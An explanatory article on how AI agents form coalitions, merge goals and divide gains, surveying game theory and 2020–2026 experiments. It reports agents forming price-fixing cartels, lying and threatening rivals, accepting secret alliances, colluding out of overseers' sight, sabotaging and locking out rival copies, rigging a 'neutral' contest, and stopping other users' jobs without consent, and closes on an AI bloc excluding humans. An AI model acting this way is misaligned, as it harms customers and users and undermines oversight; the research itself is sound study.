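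This works only if the copies resemble each other. If a seller divides its data into two parts with nothing in common, the market needs other evidence, such as linked accounts or identity checks. Conversely, two companies that independently use the same language model may produce very similar work, and a rule that merged them would underpay both.

### Can identity checks count AI agents?

Computer scientists call an attack that uses many false identities a *Sybil attack*. Burnat and Davidson cite John Douceur's 2002 argument that a distributed system can't prevent such attacks without a trusted authority or a scarce resource. Recent identity schemes for AI agents have the same limitation.

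Many of them use *decentralized identifiers*, which an agent controls with a cryptographic key, and *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements about the agent from an issuer such as an auditor. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) points out that an agent can use them across organizations and reveal only what it chooses. *AI Identity* (2026) surveys several such projects, including MCP-I, which extends the approach to agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol. *AgentDID* (Xu, 2026) adds a check, made when an agent deals with others, that its abilities and working context are still valid.

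These tools can prove that an agent holds the same key as yesterday, or that an auditor has tested it, but not that two keys belong to different owners. Some systems for people require evidence, often a biometric scan, that each account belongs to a different person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that this approach doesn't work for AI agents, which have no body to scan and cost almost nothing to duplicate. It suggests relying on model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits of money, but finds that no current standard can guarantee that agents are distinct. A fingerprint identifies the model, not the agent's owner, so two honest customers of the same AI company could be mistaken for one.

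The problem already affects agent registries. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. It cites a study by Xiong and colleagues of ratings under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for such registries. On three blockchains, the study flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as possible members of coordinated campaigns because their accounts had received their first money from the same source. A single false review, costing about 0.3 to 5.5 cents, was typically enough to lift an agent above a common trust threshold.

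Zhang and colleagues propose limiting the damage false identities can do, rather than counting agents. In their system, each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, measured in money. A payment goes through only if chains of trust from the payer to the recipient have enough unused capacity. If honest agents have extended a total of 20 to a cheat, at most 20 is at risk at any time, however many identities the cheat creates. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities. But the system has to start from a few agents that everyone assumes are honest, and new providers must pay for their first connection.

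In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use past payments as the scarce resource. They rate a service provider by tracing payments that connect the provider to businesses the buyer already trusts. They built ratings from 66 million agent transactions, then simulated attacks on 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similarities between buyers.

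Both systems help buyers choose whom to pay, but neither determines how a coalition should divide its earnings. To divide them, a platform could verify who owns each agent and count each owner as one player. An owner would then gain nothing by splitting an agent, but B and C, which have different owners, could still register as one agent and divide the extra 5 privately. Counting owners instead of agents would also give a larger share to the owners of widely copied agents. If a planner needs one coder, and a single company owns all 1,000 available copies, the company's Shapley share is 1/2 when it counts as one player, but 1/1,001 in total when each copy counts separately.

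## Can advanced agents merge their goals?

When B and C register as one agent, each keeps its own goal, and they have to divide their gains in private. In a proposed deal called a *value handshake*, agents with different goals would instead commit to pursuing one compromise goal, usually by building a new agent and handing it all their resources. Nobody has tried this with real AI systems. The idea comes from discussions on mailing lists and on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

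In *trade or merge?*, a message to one of those lists, Dai (2008) compared AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but then they spend time bargaining and enforcing contracts. They can also merge, but then they have to keep checking that managers and staff serve the owners. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their goals. They would need to check its design only once, during construction. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

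Agents could also stay separate and rewrite themselves to share one goal, but a shared goal doesn't always make two agents act as one. Suppose A and B want the same thing and earn 60 if both use a new file format, 40 if both use an old one, and nothing otherwise. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone. A jointly built successor avoids this problem because it makes both choices. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) studies when agents with a shared goal can be modeled as a single agent.

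The LessWrong page *Values handshakes* quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander. An AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and one from the Andromeda Galaxy wants thumbtacks. Both can predict that the Earth AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they could create a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

### Why a weighted sum?

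A *utility function* gives each outcome a number that measures how well it serves an agent's goal. Suppose agents A and B build a successor with 100 hours of computing time, and each agent's utility is the square root of the hours spent on its goal. Each extra hour then adds less utility than the one before. A plan for the successor is *Pareto efficient* if no other plan would be better for one agent without being worse for the other. The agents should want an efficient plan, because otherwise they could both do better.

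Each plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. If the successor may also choose between plans by lot, the points form a shape without dents, because a lottery between two plans lies on the straight line between them. The efficient plans lie on the shape's upper right edge, called the *frontier*. At any point on the frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives weights for which the plan at that point maximizes

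w_A U_A + w_B U_B.

Every efficient plan therefore maximizes some weighted sum. With equal weights, the successor spends 50 hours on each goal. With weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, it spends 80 hours on A's goal and 20 on B's. The argument doesn't determine which weights the agents should choose, so they still have to bargain.

In 1955, John Harsanyi reached the same formula from assumptions about the group's preferences. *Harsanyi's theorem* has four premises:

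- Each agent ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility.
- The successor does the same with a utility function of its own.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
- If every agent is indifferent between two prospects, so is the successor.

The successor's utility must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant. These premises alone allow negative weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) also states a stronger version of the last premise, under which the successor must prefer any prospect that is better for one agent and no worse for the rest. This makes all the weights positive.

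The fourth premise means that the successor's ranking can depend only on the agents' utilities. For the agents and the successor alike, the utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability, so the successor's utility must be a linear function of the agents' utilities. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors found several correct proofs.

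Even if the weights are constant, the relative importance of the agents' goals changes over time when some agents are more patient than others. Suppose A values each day's results at 90% of the previous day's, and B at 50%. A's goal then becomes 1.8 times as important relative to B's with each day, and about 19 times as important after five days. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that a merged agent in this position needs rewards that depend on the past as well as on the current situation.

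### When the frontier is flat

Now suppose every hour is worth as much to an agent as the last. The two utilities add up to 100 however the successor divides its time, so the frontier is a straight line. If A's weight is even slightly larger than B's, the successor spends all 100 hours on A's goal. If the weights are equal, every division is equally good. For example, if A wants as many paperclips as possible, B wants as many thumbtacks as possible, and both are equally easy to make, a successor with weights of 60 and 40 would make only paperclips rather than a 60–40 mix.

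One remedy is to bargain over a lottery instead. The successor has a 60% chance of receiving weights that favor A and a 40% chance of receiving weights that favor B. Before the draw, A expects 60 hours and B expects 40.

Dividing the hours would work equally well here, but sometimes only a lottery works. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that succeeds only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that needs 60% for staples. An even split would fail both. Suppose their successor would have an 80% chance of success if it pursued the paperclip goal and a 79% chance if it pursued the staple goal. If it maximized the plain sum of the two utilities, it would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Choosing the goal by a fair coin toss would give each AI about a 40% chance of success.

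An agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, so the successor would have no reason of its own to toss the coin. The founders have to make the toss part of the deal, and the loser must be unable to back out afterwards.

### When the agents disagree about the facts

Dai also described two AIs that find a safe with a combination lock. Each would gain 3 from the contents, and an attempt to open the safe costs the equivalent of 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess at the combination, but their guesses differ. On its own, each AI expects to gain 2.7 from an attempt before the cost, so it would try. If they merged and averaged their beliefs, the successor would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt, and leave the safe closed. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

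Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what an efficient deal looks like when the parties' beliefs differ. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the sensors show red and to Bob when they show green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

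No robot with fixed weights can match that deal for both of them. Critch proved that an efficient policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's initial weight by the probability which that party's beliefs gave to what the robot has observed:

current weight of j ∝ w_j × P_j(observations, given the robot's actions).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 9 × 30 = 270, and halving it scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200, so Alice gets it all. If both had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's.

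The robot in effect settles a bet between the parties. A party that predicts badly loses influence over the future, even though its goal is just as worthwhile as before. It agrees to this in advance because it expects to win the bet.

Some economists have reached more pessimistic conclusions. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that, under two conditions about respecting unanimous preferences, a group can take all its members' preferences into account only if they share a single set of probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that even slight differences in probabilities can force a planner to follow just one individual. Unlike Critch's robot, the planner in both papers applies the same beliefs to everybody's interests.

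Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't seen, she should learn from his opinion before betting against it. Alice and Bob might also lie about their beliefs or goals to get better terms.

### A merger is also a coalition

Suppose A, B and C consider merging into a successor that will earn 90, and each cares only about its expected earnings. The frontier is flat, so they agree to draw lots to decide whose goal the successor will serve. If A wins with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9, their expected earnings are 40, 30 and 20, which are also their Shapley values. No pair could do better by merging without the third agent.

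If the chances were 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C, A and B would together expect only 54, but they could earn 60 by merging without C. Until the agents hand over their resources, a merger of all three will last only if no pair would gain more by merging without the third. In the game where every pair can earn 90, some pair would gain more that way whatever the weights. Dai's prediction of a single merged agent therefore doesn't follow from the gains of cooperation alone.

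The order of mergers matters too. Under the Shapley value, any two of these agents gain 5 by posing as one. They would gain the same by merging before bargaining with the third, so the agents might race to find a partner.

### How threats affect the weights

The examples so far count what agents lose by not cooperating, but agents may also be able to harm each other. Suppose two AIs can either build or fight, with these payoffs:

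| | Agent 2 builds | Agent 2 fights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 builds | 5 and 5 | 1 and 4 |
| Agent 1 fights | 6 and 1 | 3 and 1 |

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, divide such a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the agents choose the largest total, here 10, and get half each. In the competitive part, each agent tries to come out ahead, and agent 1's score is half the difference between its payoff and agent 2's. Agent 1 can guarantee itself a score of 1 by fighting, and agent 2 can hold it to 1 by fighting back. The *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value, adds the two parts together:

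- Agent 1 gets 5 + 1 = 6.
- Agent 2 gets 5 − 1 = 4.

Both agents build instead of fighting, and agent 2 gives agent 1 a unit because it would do worse in a fight. If they merged, they could get the same result by giving agent 1's goal a 60% chance in the lottery.

A threat can be nonviolent, such as a threat to compete for the same customers. Kalai and Kalai describe two hot-dog sellers who can each go to a beach or an airport. If both go to the beach, the first earns $300 and the second $100. If the second goes to the airport instead, the first earns $600 and the second $80. The coco value gives the first $440 and the second $240, so the first pays the second $160 to stay away from the beach.

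The coco value also accounts for what a threat costs the agent that makes it. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives an example in which two players can earn 6 together, and player 1 can threaten to leave both with nothing. The coco value gives each player 3. If carrying out the threat might cost player 1 an extra 1, player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 3.5. The Shapley value based on worst-case characteristic functions ignores this cost, so it would be 3.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2 in both versions.

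#### More than two agents

The coco value relies on von Neumann's theorem that a two-player zero-sum game has a definite value. With three agents, the outcome of a conflict depends on who sides with whom. *On the difficulty of extending the coco value* (2019) proves that Kalai and Kalai's axioms contradict each other for more than two players if we add a mild condition about players who have no influence.

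One of those axioms is that a player whose payoff is always higher than another's must have a higher value. Suppose agent 1 always earns 1 and affects nobody. Agent 2 earns nothing itself but can grant or refuse agent 3 a permit worth 100. The axiom requires agent 1 to have a higher value than agent 2, even though agent 2 could reasonably demand 50 for the permit.

Kohlberg and Neyman drop this axiom and use others that determine a unique value for any number of players. For each coalition S, they calculate δ(S), the largest lead in total payoff that S can guarantee over all the other players combined. To find agent i's value, they average δ(S) over the coalitions of each size that contain i, then average the results over all sizes.

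If A, B and C can't harm each other, δ(A) is 0 − 20 = −20, because B and C would earn 20 together. The average δ for A's two pairs is (60 + 40)/2 = 50, and δ(ABC) is 90. A's value is therefore (−20 + 50 + 90)/3 = 40, which is its Shapley value. If C can sabotage A and B's program, reducing their earnings by 30 without losing anything itself, the values of A, B and C change from 40, 30 and 20 to 35, 25 and 30, so C gains 10 even though it is no more useful than before.

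Even this method can be extended in more than one natural way when agents interact over a long period. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2023) examines two extensions. One measures each coalition's threats over the entire future, and the other applies the formula again at every step. They always give the same result for two players but can differ for three.

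### What could prevent a merger?

#### No utility function to merge

A language model's goals are not written down as a formula. Defenders of goal merging reply that agents could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, or negotiate over how to train a successor.

Agents could also combine their behavior directly. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats agents as probability distributions and combines them by *logarithmic pooling*. This method raises each agent's probabilities to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results together for each option, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose one agent gives three options probabilities of 80%, 2% and 18%, and another gives them 2%, 80% and 18%. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are about 29%, 29% and 42%, so the third option, a compromise both agents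 find tolerable, becomes the most likely. A simple average would make it the least likely, at 18%.

These methods may favor agents with simple goals, which are easier to state and combine. Agents with complicated goals might then face pressure to simplify them, perhaps before they understand what they would lose.

#### No way to check the successor

Dai thought that checking a new agent during its construction would be much easier than proving what program an existing one runs. That is less reassuring if the successor is a neural network that nobody can interpret. If the agents can verify the design, handing over their resources is less of a problem, because they could program the successor to serve only one agent's goal if the other withholds its resources.

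Ensuring that agents bargain honestly is harder. An agent might exaggerate how much it wants something, or even rewrite itself so that the exaggeration becomes true. The other side could look for the agent's original goal in the agent's training records, if it can obtain them.

#### Rewards for making threats

If threats improve an agent's terms, agents have a reason to prepare more of them. Suppose each AI in the building-and-fighting example can spend 1 on weapons that improve its score in the competitive part by 2. If only agent 1 does, it gets 8 − 1 = 7 instead of 6. If both do, the weapons cancel out and the agents get 5 and 3 instead of 6 and 4.

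Agents could refuse to give in to threats that the other side makes only to win concessions. But they would first have to agree on what counts as such a threat. Refusing to work for low pay is ordinary bargaining and threatening to destroy a rival's factory is extortion, but many cases lie in between.

#### Splitting may be simpler

Instead of merging, two AIs could divide the available resources and pursue their goals separately. Each would keep its own goal, and neither would have to trust a joint successor. *What is a "value handshake"?* suggests that AIs would merge if their goals were compatible and divide the resources if they were not.

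Merging can use resources better than dividing them. Suppose one region can produce 10 paperclips or 4 thumbtacks, and another can produce 4 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If two AIs, one making paperclips and the other thumbtacks, each take half of each region, they make 7 of each item, while a merged agent could make 10 of each. But the AIs could get the same result by trading land. Merging has a clearer advantage when trading takes many resources, when borders are hard to defend, or when a goal requires more than half of the total resources.

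### Would one human-aligned AI be enough?

*What is a "value handshake"?* suggests that if at least one of several powerful AIs is aligned with humans, meaning that it wants what is good for people, it could carry human interests into the merged goal. Humans might then keep a share of the future even if every other AI were indifferent to them.

This assumes that the other AIs need the aligned one. If they can achieve just as much without it, the aligned AI gets nothing in the core, like C after a second, equally good tester arrives. Whether AI systems would form such a bloc against humans is a separate question.

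People may gain little even if the aligned AI joins the merger. In the example with square-root utilities, a weight of 10% secures only 1.2 of the 100 hours. If every hour is equally valuable, that weight secures none. A lottery with a 10% chance of winning leaves people with nothing nine times out of ten. The outlook is much better if human needs take few resources to meet. Suppose one hour is enough to raise the aligned AI's utility from 0 to 100, while each hour is worth 1 to the other AI. Any weight above about 1% then secures that hour.

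Caring about people could also weaken the aligned AI's bargaining position. Suppose it and an equally strong rival would otherwise get 5 each, and the rival can threaten people with harm that the aligned AI values at −6 and the rival values at 0. If the aligned AI can't make a threat in return, the coco value gives it only 2 and its rival 8. Under Critch's rule, the aligned AI could also lose influence after the merger if its beliefs turned out to be less accurate than the rival's.

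The safeguards that keep an AI aligned might prevent it from merging. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* considers an AI that is *corrigible*, meaning that humans can shut it down or change how it and its successors work. Such an AI apparently could not merge with one that rejects human control, because their successor can't both accept and refuse a shutdown. Its developers would have to choose between keeping that control and letting it merge.

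## Do AI agents form coalitions in practice?

Researchers have often put AI agents in situations where they could form a group, bargain over shares or shut a participant out. The agents frequently formed coalitions, though nobody has merged the goals of real AI systems. How much we can conclude from these coalitions depends on whether the researchers told the agents to form groups, rewarded them for it, or did neither.

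### Learning agents before language models

Two papers from 2020 studied agents that used *deep reinforcement learning* (reinforcement learning with neural networks). In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues let agents propose teams and ways to split the team's reward. Agreements were binding. The agents started without a bargaining strategy but learned to earn more than hand-written programs, and the shares they negotiated were broadly in line with the Shapley value.

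In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues studied games in which players can gain only at each other's expense. With three players, two can do well by combining against the third, but each may do even better by betraying its partner. Agents that learned from their own rewards failed to form alliances until they could sign contracts with each other. Tewolde and colleagues later found that contracts also help language models cooperate.

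### Groups that the researchers asked for

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* reports an experiment in which six language-model agents sorted themselves into groups and answered questions about mathematics, facts and logic. Two agents used GPT-4, two used Claude 3 Opus and two used Llama 3, all in versions from 2024. In each round, one agent could move to a group it preferred. An episode ended when no agent preferred another group, or after 30 rounds. The experiment compared six ways of choosing groups, with 400 episodes for each.

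| How the agents chose | Stable outcomes | Same preference when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | – |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 71% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Majority of several reasoning attempts | 62.7% | 79% |
| Coalition-reasoning prompt | 73.2% | 86% |

The coalition-reasoning prompt instructed each agent to compare the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, and estimate how well each group would do and how much overhead coordination would add.

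An outcome counted as Nash stable if no agent said it would rather move. But the agents' answers often seem to have conflicted with their payoffs, which the researchers set with a formula. A group's value was its best skill level in each subject, averaged over the three subjects, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × (group size)^1.3, and the members shared this value equally. By this formula, each of the six agents gets more than 0.51 alone, less than 0.20 in any pair, and even less in larger groups. So of the 203 possible structures, only the one in which every agent works alone is stable.

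Even random groupings passed the test 28.3% of the time. In one episode that the paper counts as stable, an agent working alone chose to join two others. The percentages therefore measure how consistently the agents answered questions about their preferences, not whether they found the groups that gave them the highest payoffs.

Telling agents to form teams does not ensure that they work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game. Agents using older models edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and few of those changes reached the finished program. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their changes.

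#### A simulated government

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated talks between the three parties that governed Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, after the 2019 election. The researchers trained one language model per party to defend that party's manifesto. The model for the largest party, N-VA, also played the broker who drafted the agreement. Because the researchers fixed the coalition's members in advance, the simulation shows how the parties shaped a joint program but not which parties would have formed a coalition.

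Another model then traced each policy in the agreement back to the manifestos. A party scored 3 points for a policy that survived intact, 2 for one that survived in a weaker form, and 1 for contributing to a compromise. The table shows the average over three simulations, each covering 22 policy areas.

| Party | Seats | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 35 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
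| CD&V | 19 | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 16 | 22.9% | 28.2% |

The Flemish parliament has 124 seats, and no two of these parties held a majority. If no other party could replace any of them, all three were essential, and the Shapley value would give each a third. Each party's simulated share lies between a third and its share of the seats. However, the researchers had given the broker each party's Banzhaf index, so the simulated shares partly reflect that information.

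About 46% of the simulated policies at least partly matched the real agreement, but only 10% matched it fully. The language model dates from 2025, so its training data may have included the agreement.

### Leaving somebody out when it pays

In other experiments, each agent has to earn as much as it can, and forming a coalition is one way to do so. In Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), a language model played the representatives of three groups. One representative chose a plan and all three voted on it. If the vote failed, each group received a fallback payment. One game had these payoffs:

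| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| The second group's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another available plan | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The proposer and the third representative voted for the offer, so it would have passed under majority rule. This game required unanimity, and the second representative blocked it.

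Ali compared the two voting rules in 12 similar games with GPT-4.1, collecting 24 offers under each. Fifteen offers passed under majority rule, and each left one group worse off than it would have been with no deal. Only two passed under unanimity, and both made every group better off. The veto protected the weakest group but usually left all three with the no-deal fallback.

In the game above, the proposer ended up with 41 points, although it could have offered a plan that gave its own group 57 and also helped the others, so selfishness alone does not explain the proposers' behavior. Ali ran 60 games of this type with the model Qwen3-Next-80B. In every game, the representative at risk asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but the proposer put such a plan to a vote only six times. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to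 31, and all of these offers passed. Choosing plans at random would have produced about 30 such offers, so even with this help the proposer did little better than chance.

#### Cartels

Sellers can form a coalition against their customers. In another experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximize its own profit. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per item, and 30 customers each buy one item from the cheapest seller. If all three charge 16, each serves ten customers and earns 60. A seller that cuts its price to 15 serves all 30 and earns 150. Competition should therefore push the price down towards 10, unless sellers expect the others to retaliate or can agree not to undercut each other.

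Anthropic's seller agents began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel. In the first round, one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Their instructions did not mention collusion, but their assigned goal was profit, which collusion raises.

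Training can also encourage cartels. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels, according to Anderson. Anthropic attributed this to training Claude on business tasks and training it to resist hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

#### Accepting a secret alliance

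Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would join a secret alliance if they were free to refuse. In a four-player game, one agent received an offer of a private channel or secret strategic advice, with a warning that this would be unfair to the others. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the alliance began only if the partner also agreed.

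Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. An alliance needed two willing members, so some agents that accepted still ended up without one. For example, GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret advice, but it invited Claude 97% of the time and Claude refused, so only 3% of these offers led to an alliance.

The refusals depended on how the offer was worded. When it did not mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the advice about half the time. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also refused the offer when it mentioned unfairness but accepted the neutral version. A refusal may therefore be only a response to certain warning words.

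The instruction to win affected some models' choices. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the advice 14% of the time, down from 100%, but it still always accepted the private channel. The open models that had accepted both offers continued to do so.

Zeng and Rudzicz also had four small open models keep playing after forming alliances. Alliance members worked together against the other players and created lasting gaps in the scores. Members given the secret advice were partly following instructions, since it told them not to challenge a partner's suspected bluffs.

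### Hidden coalitions inside a team

Coalitions are more surprising among agents that share a goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on shared tasks, such as assigning software jobs or scheduling hospital patients. The researchers opened a private channel between two members of each team, and in some runs also told the pair to maximize their combined reward.

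To detect collusion, the researchers measured each agent's *regret*, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. A pair has an advantage if its average regret is lower than that of the other agents. The researchers also had another language model rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change after the private channel opened | No further instructions | Told to maximize the pair's reward |
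|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage increased | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The increases without instructions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "unprompted collusion", could be due to chance. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 of 19 would go up about a third of the time, and at least 15 only about 1% of the time. One of the "unprompted" messages just tells the partner which job the sender is taking, so that they don't both choose it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. It is therefore good evidence that agents collude when told to, but only weak evidence that they do so on their own.

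Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then chose actions that did not fit the plan. A coalition's success also depended on its members' power. In the hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

Outside such experiments, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated without permission in a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more inclined to defer to other agents, so training may have encouraged this behavior even though nobody asked for it.

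### Conflict, takeovers and truces

Agents with different goals can also clash, even when they run on the same model. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to convert it to a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first, and the program could end up in only one language. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

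Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, for example by shutting down rival programs or locking rivals out. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed on a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or never settled.

Agents that made a truce often removed their harmful code, explained their conflicting instructions and asked a human to decide. But more capable agents were not always more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards.

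In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent that favored Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably help Rust, and it won. The agents made and kept their agreement without outside enforcement, but the two that lost abandoned what their users had asked for.

#### Gains that a group fails to reach

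Agents may also miss gains that a compromise would bring. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result.

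| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can communicate | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot communicate | 7% | 2% |

As teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Agents running on Sonnet 5 did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs in which this happened usually finished work of greater total value than other runs of the same scenario, so respecting every user's claim may have lowered that total.

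Paliskara and colleagues solved much of the problem by adding a leader with no jobs of its own. When they told the leader to rank jobs by value, Claude teams with four or eight users did better than a single agent serving all the users. In the three-agent example, v(ABC) is 90 because the agents know how to divide the work, but in these teams the full group's value depended on having a leader to decide whose work should come first.

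Some failures had a simpler cause, which was that agents acted before reading their messages. In another setting, agents placed a group order or booking together. One user's special request reached the agent making the final choice in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent had seen it before committing in only 47% to 67%. With Opus 5, 73% of previously failed runs succeeded when a check made agents read their messages first, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the check.

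### Agreement or similarity?

Copies of a model may act together because they have agreed to, or because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In cooperative game theory, they are a coalition only if they have an agreement, but the results can look identical either way.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens. In groups of identical models with no messages and no manager, the cooperation rate was 100% for Claude, 96% for Gemini, 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. The Claude agents had no way to make a pact, although their cooperation might look like one to an observer.

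Anthropic saw similar behavior in open-ended work. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to their separate versions of a program's code. Choosing alike helps when agents need to agree on something, such as a file format. It can hurt when they need different roles, because if three agents all start coding, nobody is left to plan or test. In one run, agents that shared a job queue flooded it with requests, and the system accepted only 117 out of 2.4 million.

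Agents that could communicate did not always form alliances. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, Anthropic's agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

The sellers' behavior is harder to explain. Those with a private channel clearly made an agreement, but those without one also set similar prices, so the agreement may not have been necessary. The public list let sellers react to each other, as human sellers can without speaking. The agents may also have set similar prices because they reasoned similarly.

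An experimenter could replace one seller with a simple program that always undercuts the rest. The other sellers would probably be following a habit if they kept their prices high, but they would be responding to the program if they cut their prices until it raised its own. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar design in a different game, in which six players share the risk of a collective loss. In some games, one language model plays with five scripted players, while others mix two models.

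Similarity alone can't explain the contests between the Mythos 5 agents. The three copies had different goals, discussed how to settle their dispute, and ended up with one winner and two losers. Running on the same model may still have made it easier for them to accept the same rules.

Blocking private messages makes it harder for agents to agree to collude, but identical agents may still make the same choices without an agreement. Using different models may reduce this similarity, but it does not rule out agreements. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always invited GPT-4.1, a model from a rival company, to share its secret advice, and GPT-4.1 almost always accepted.

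## Could AI agents form a bloc that leaves humans out?

Anthropic's seller agents formed a cartel against their customers, who had no say in the agreement. More capable AI systems might one day do the same to humanity, keeping almost everything and leaving people with little. The argument for this worry has three premises:

1. AI systems can coordinate with one another better than with humans.
2. They can produce most of what they want without humans.
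3. They can take what humans hold, at a cost they are willing to pay.

AI systems can't yet produce much without humans, because people build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centers. Robots may eventually do that work. Whether AI agents would then leave humans out would depend heavily on coordination and on how much they would lose by taking things, as a small example shows.

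### What a united bloc could take

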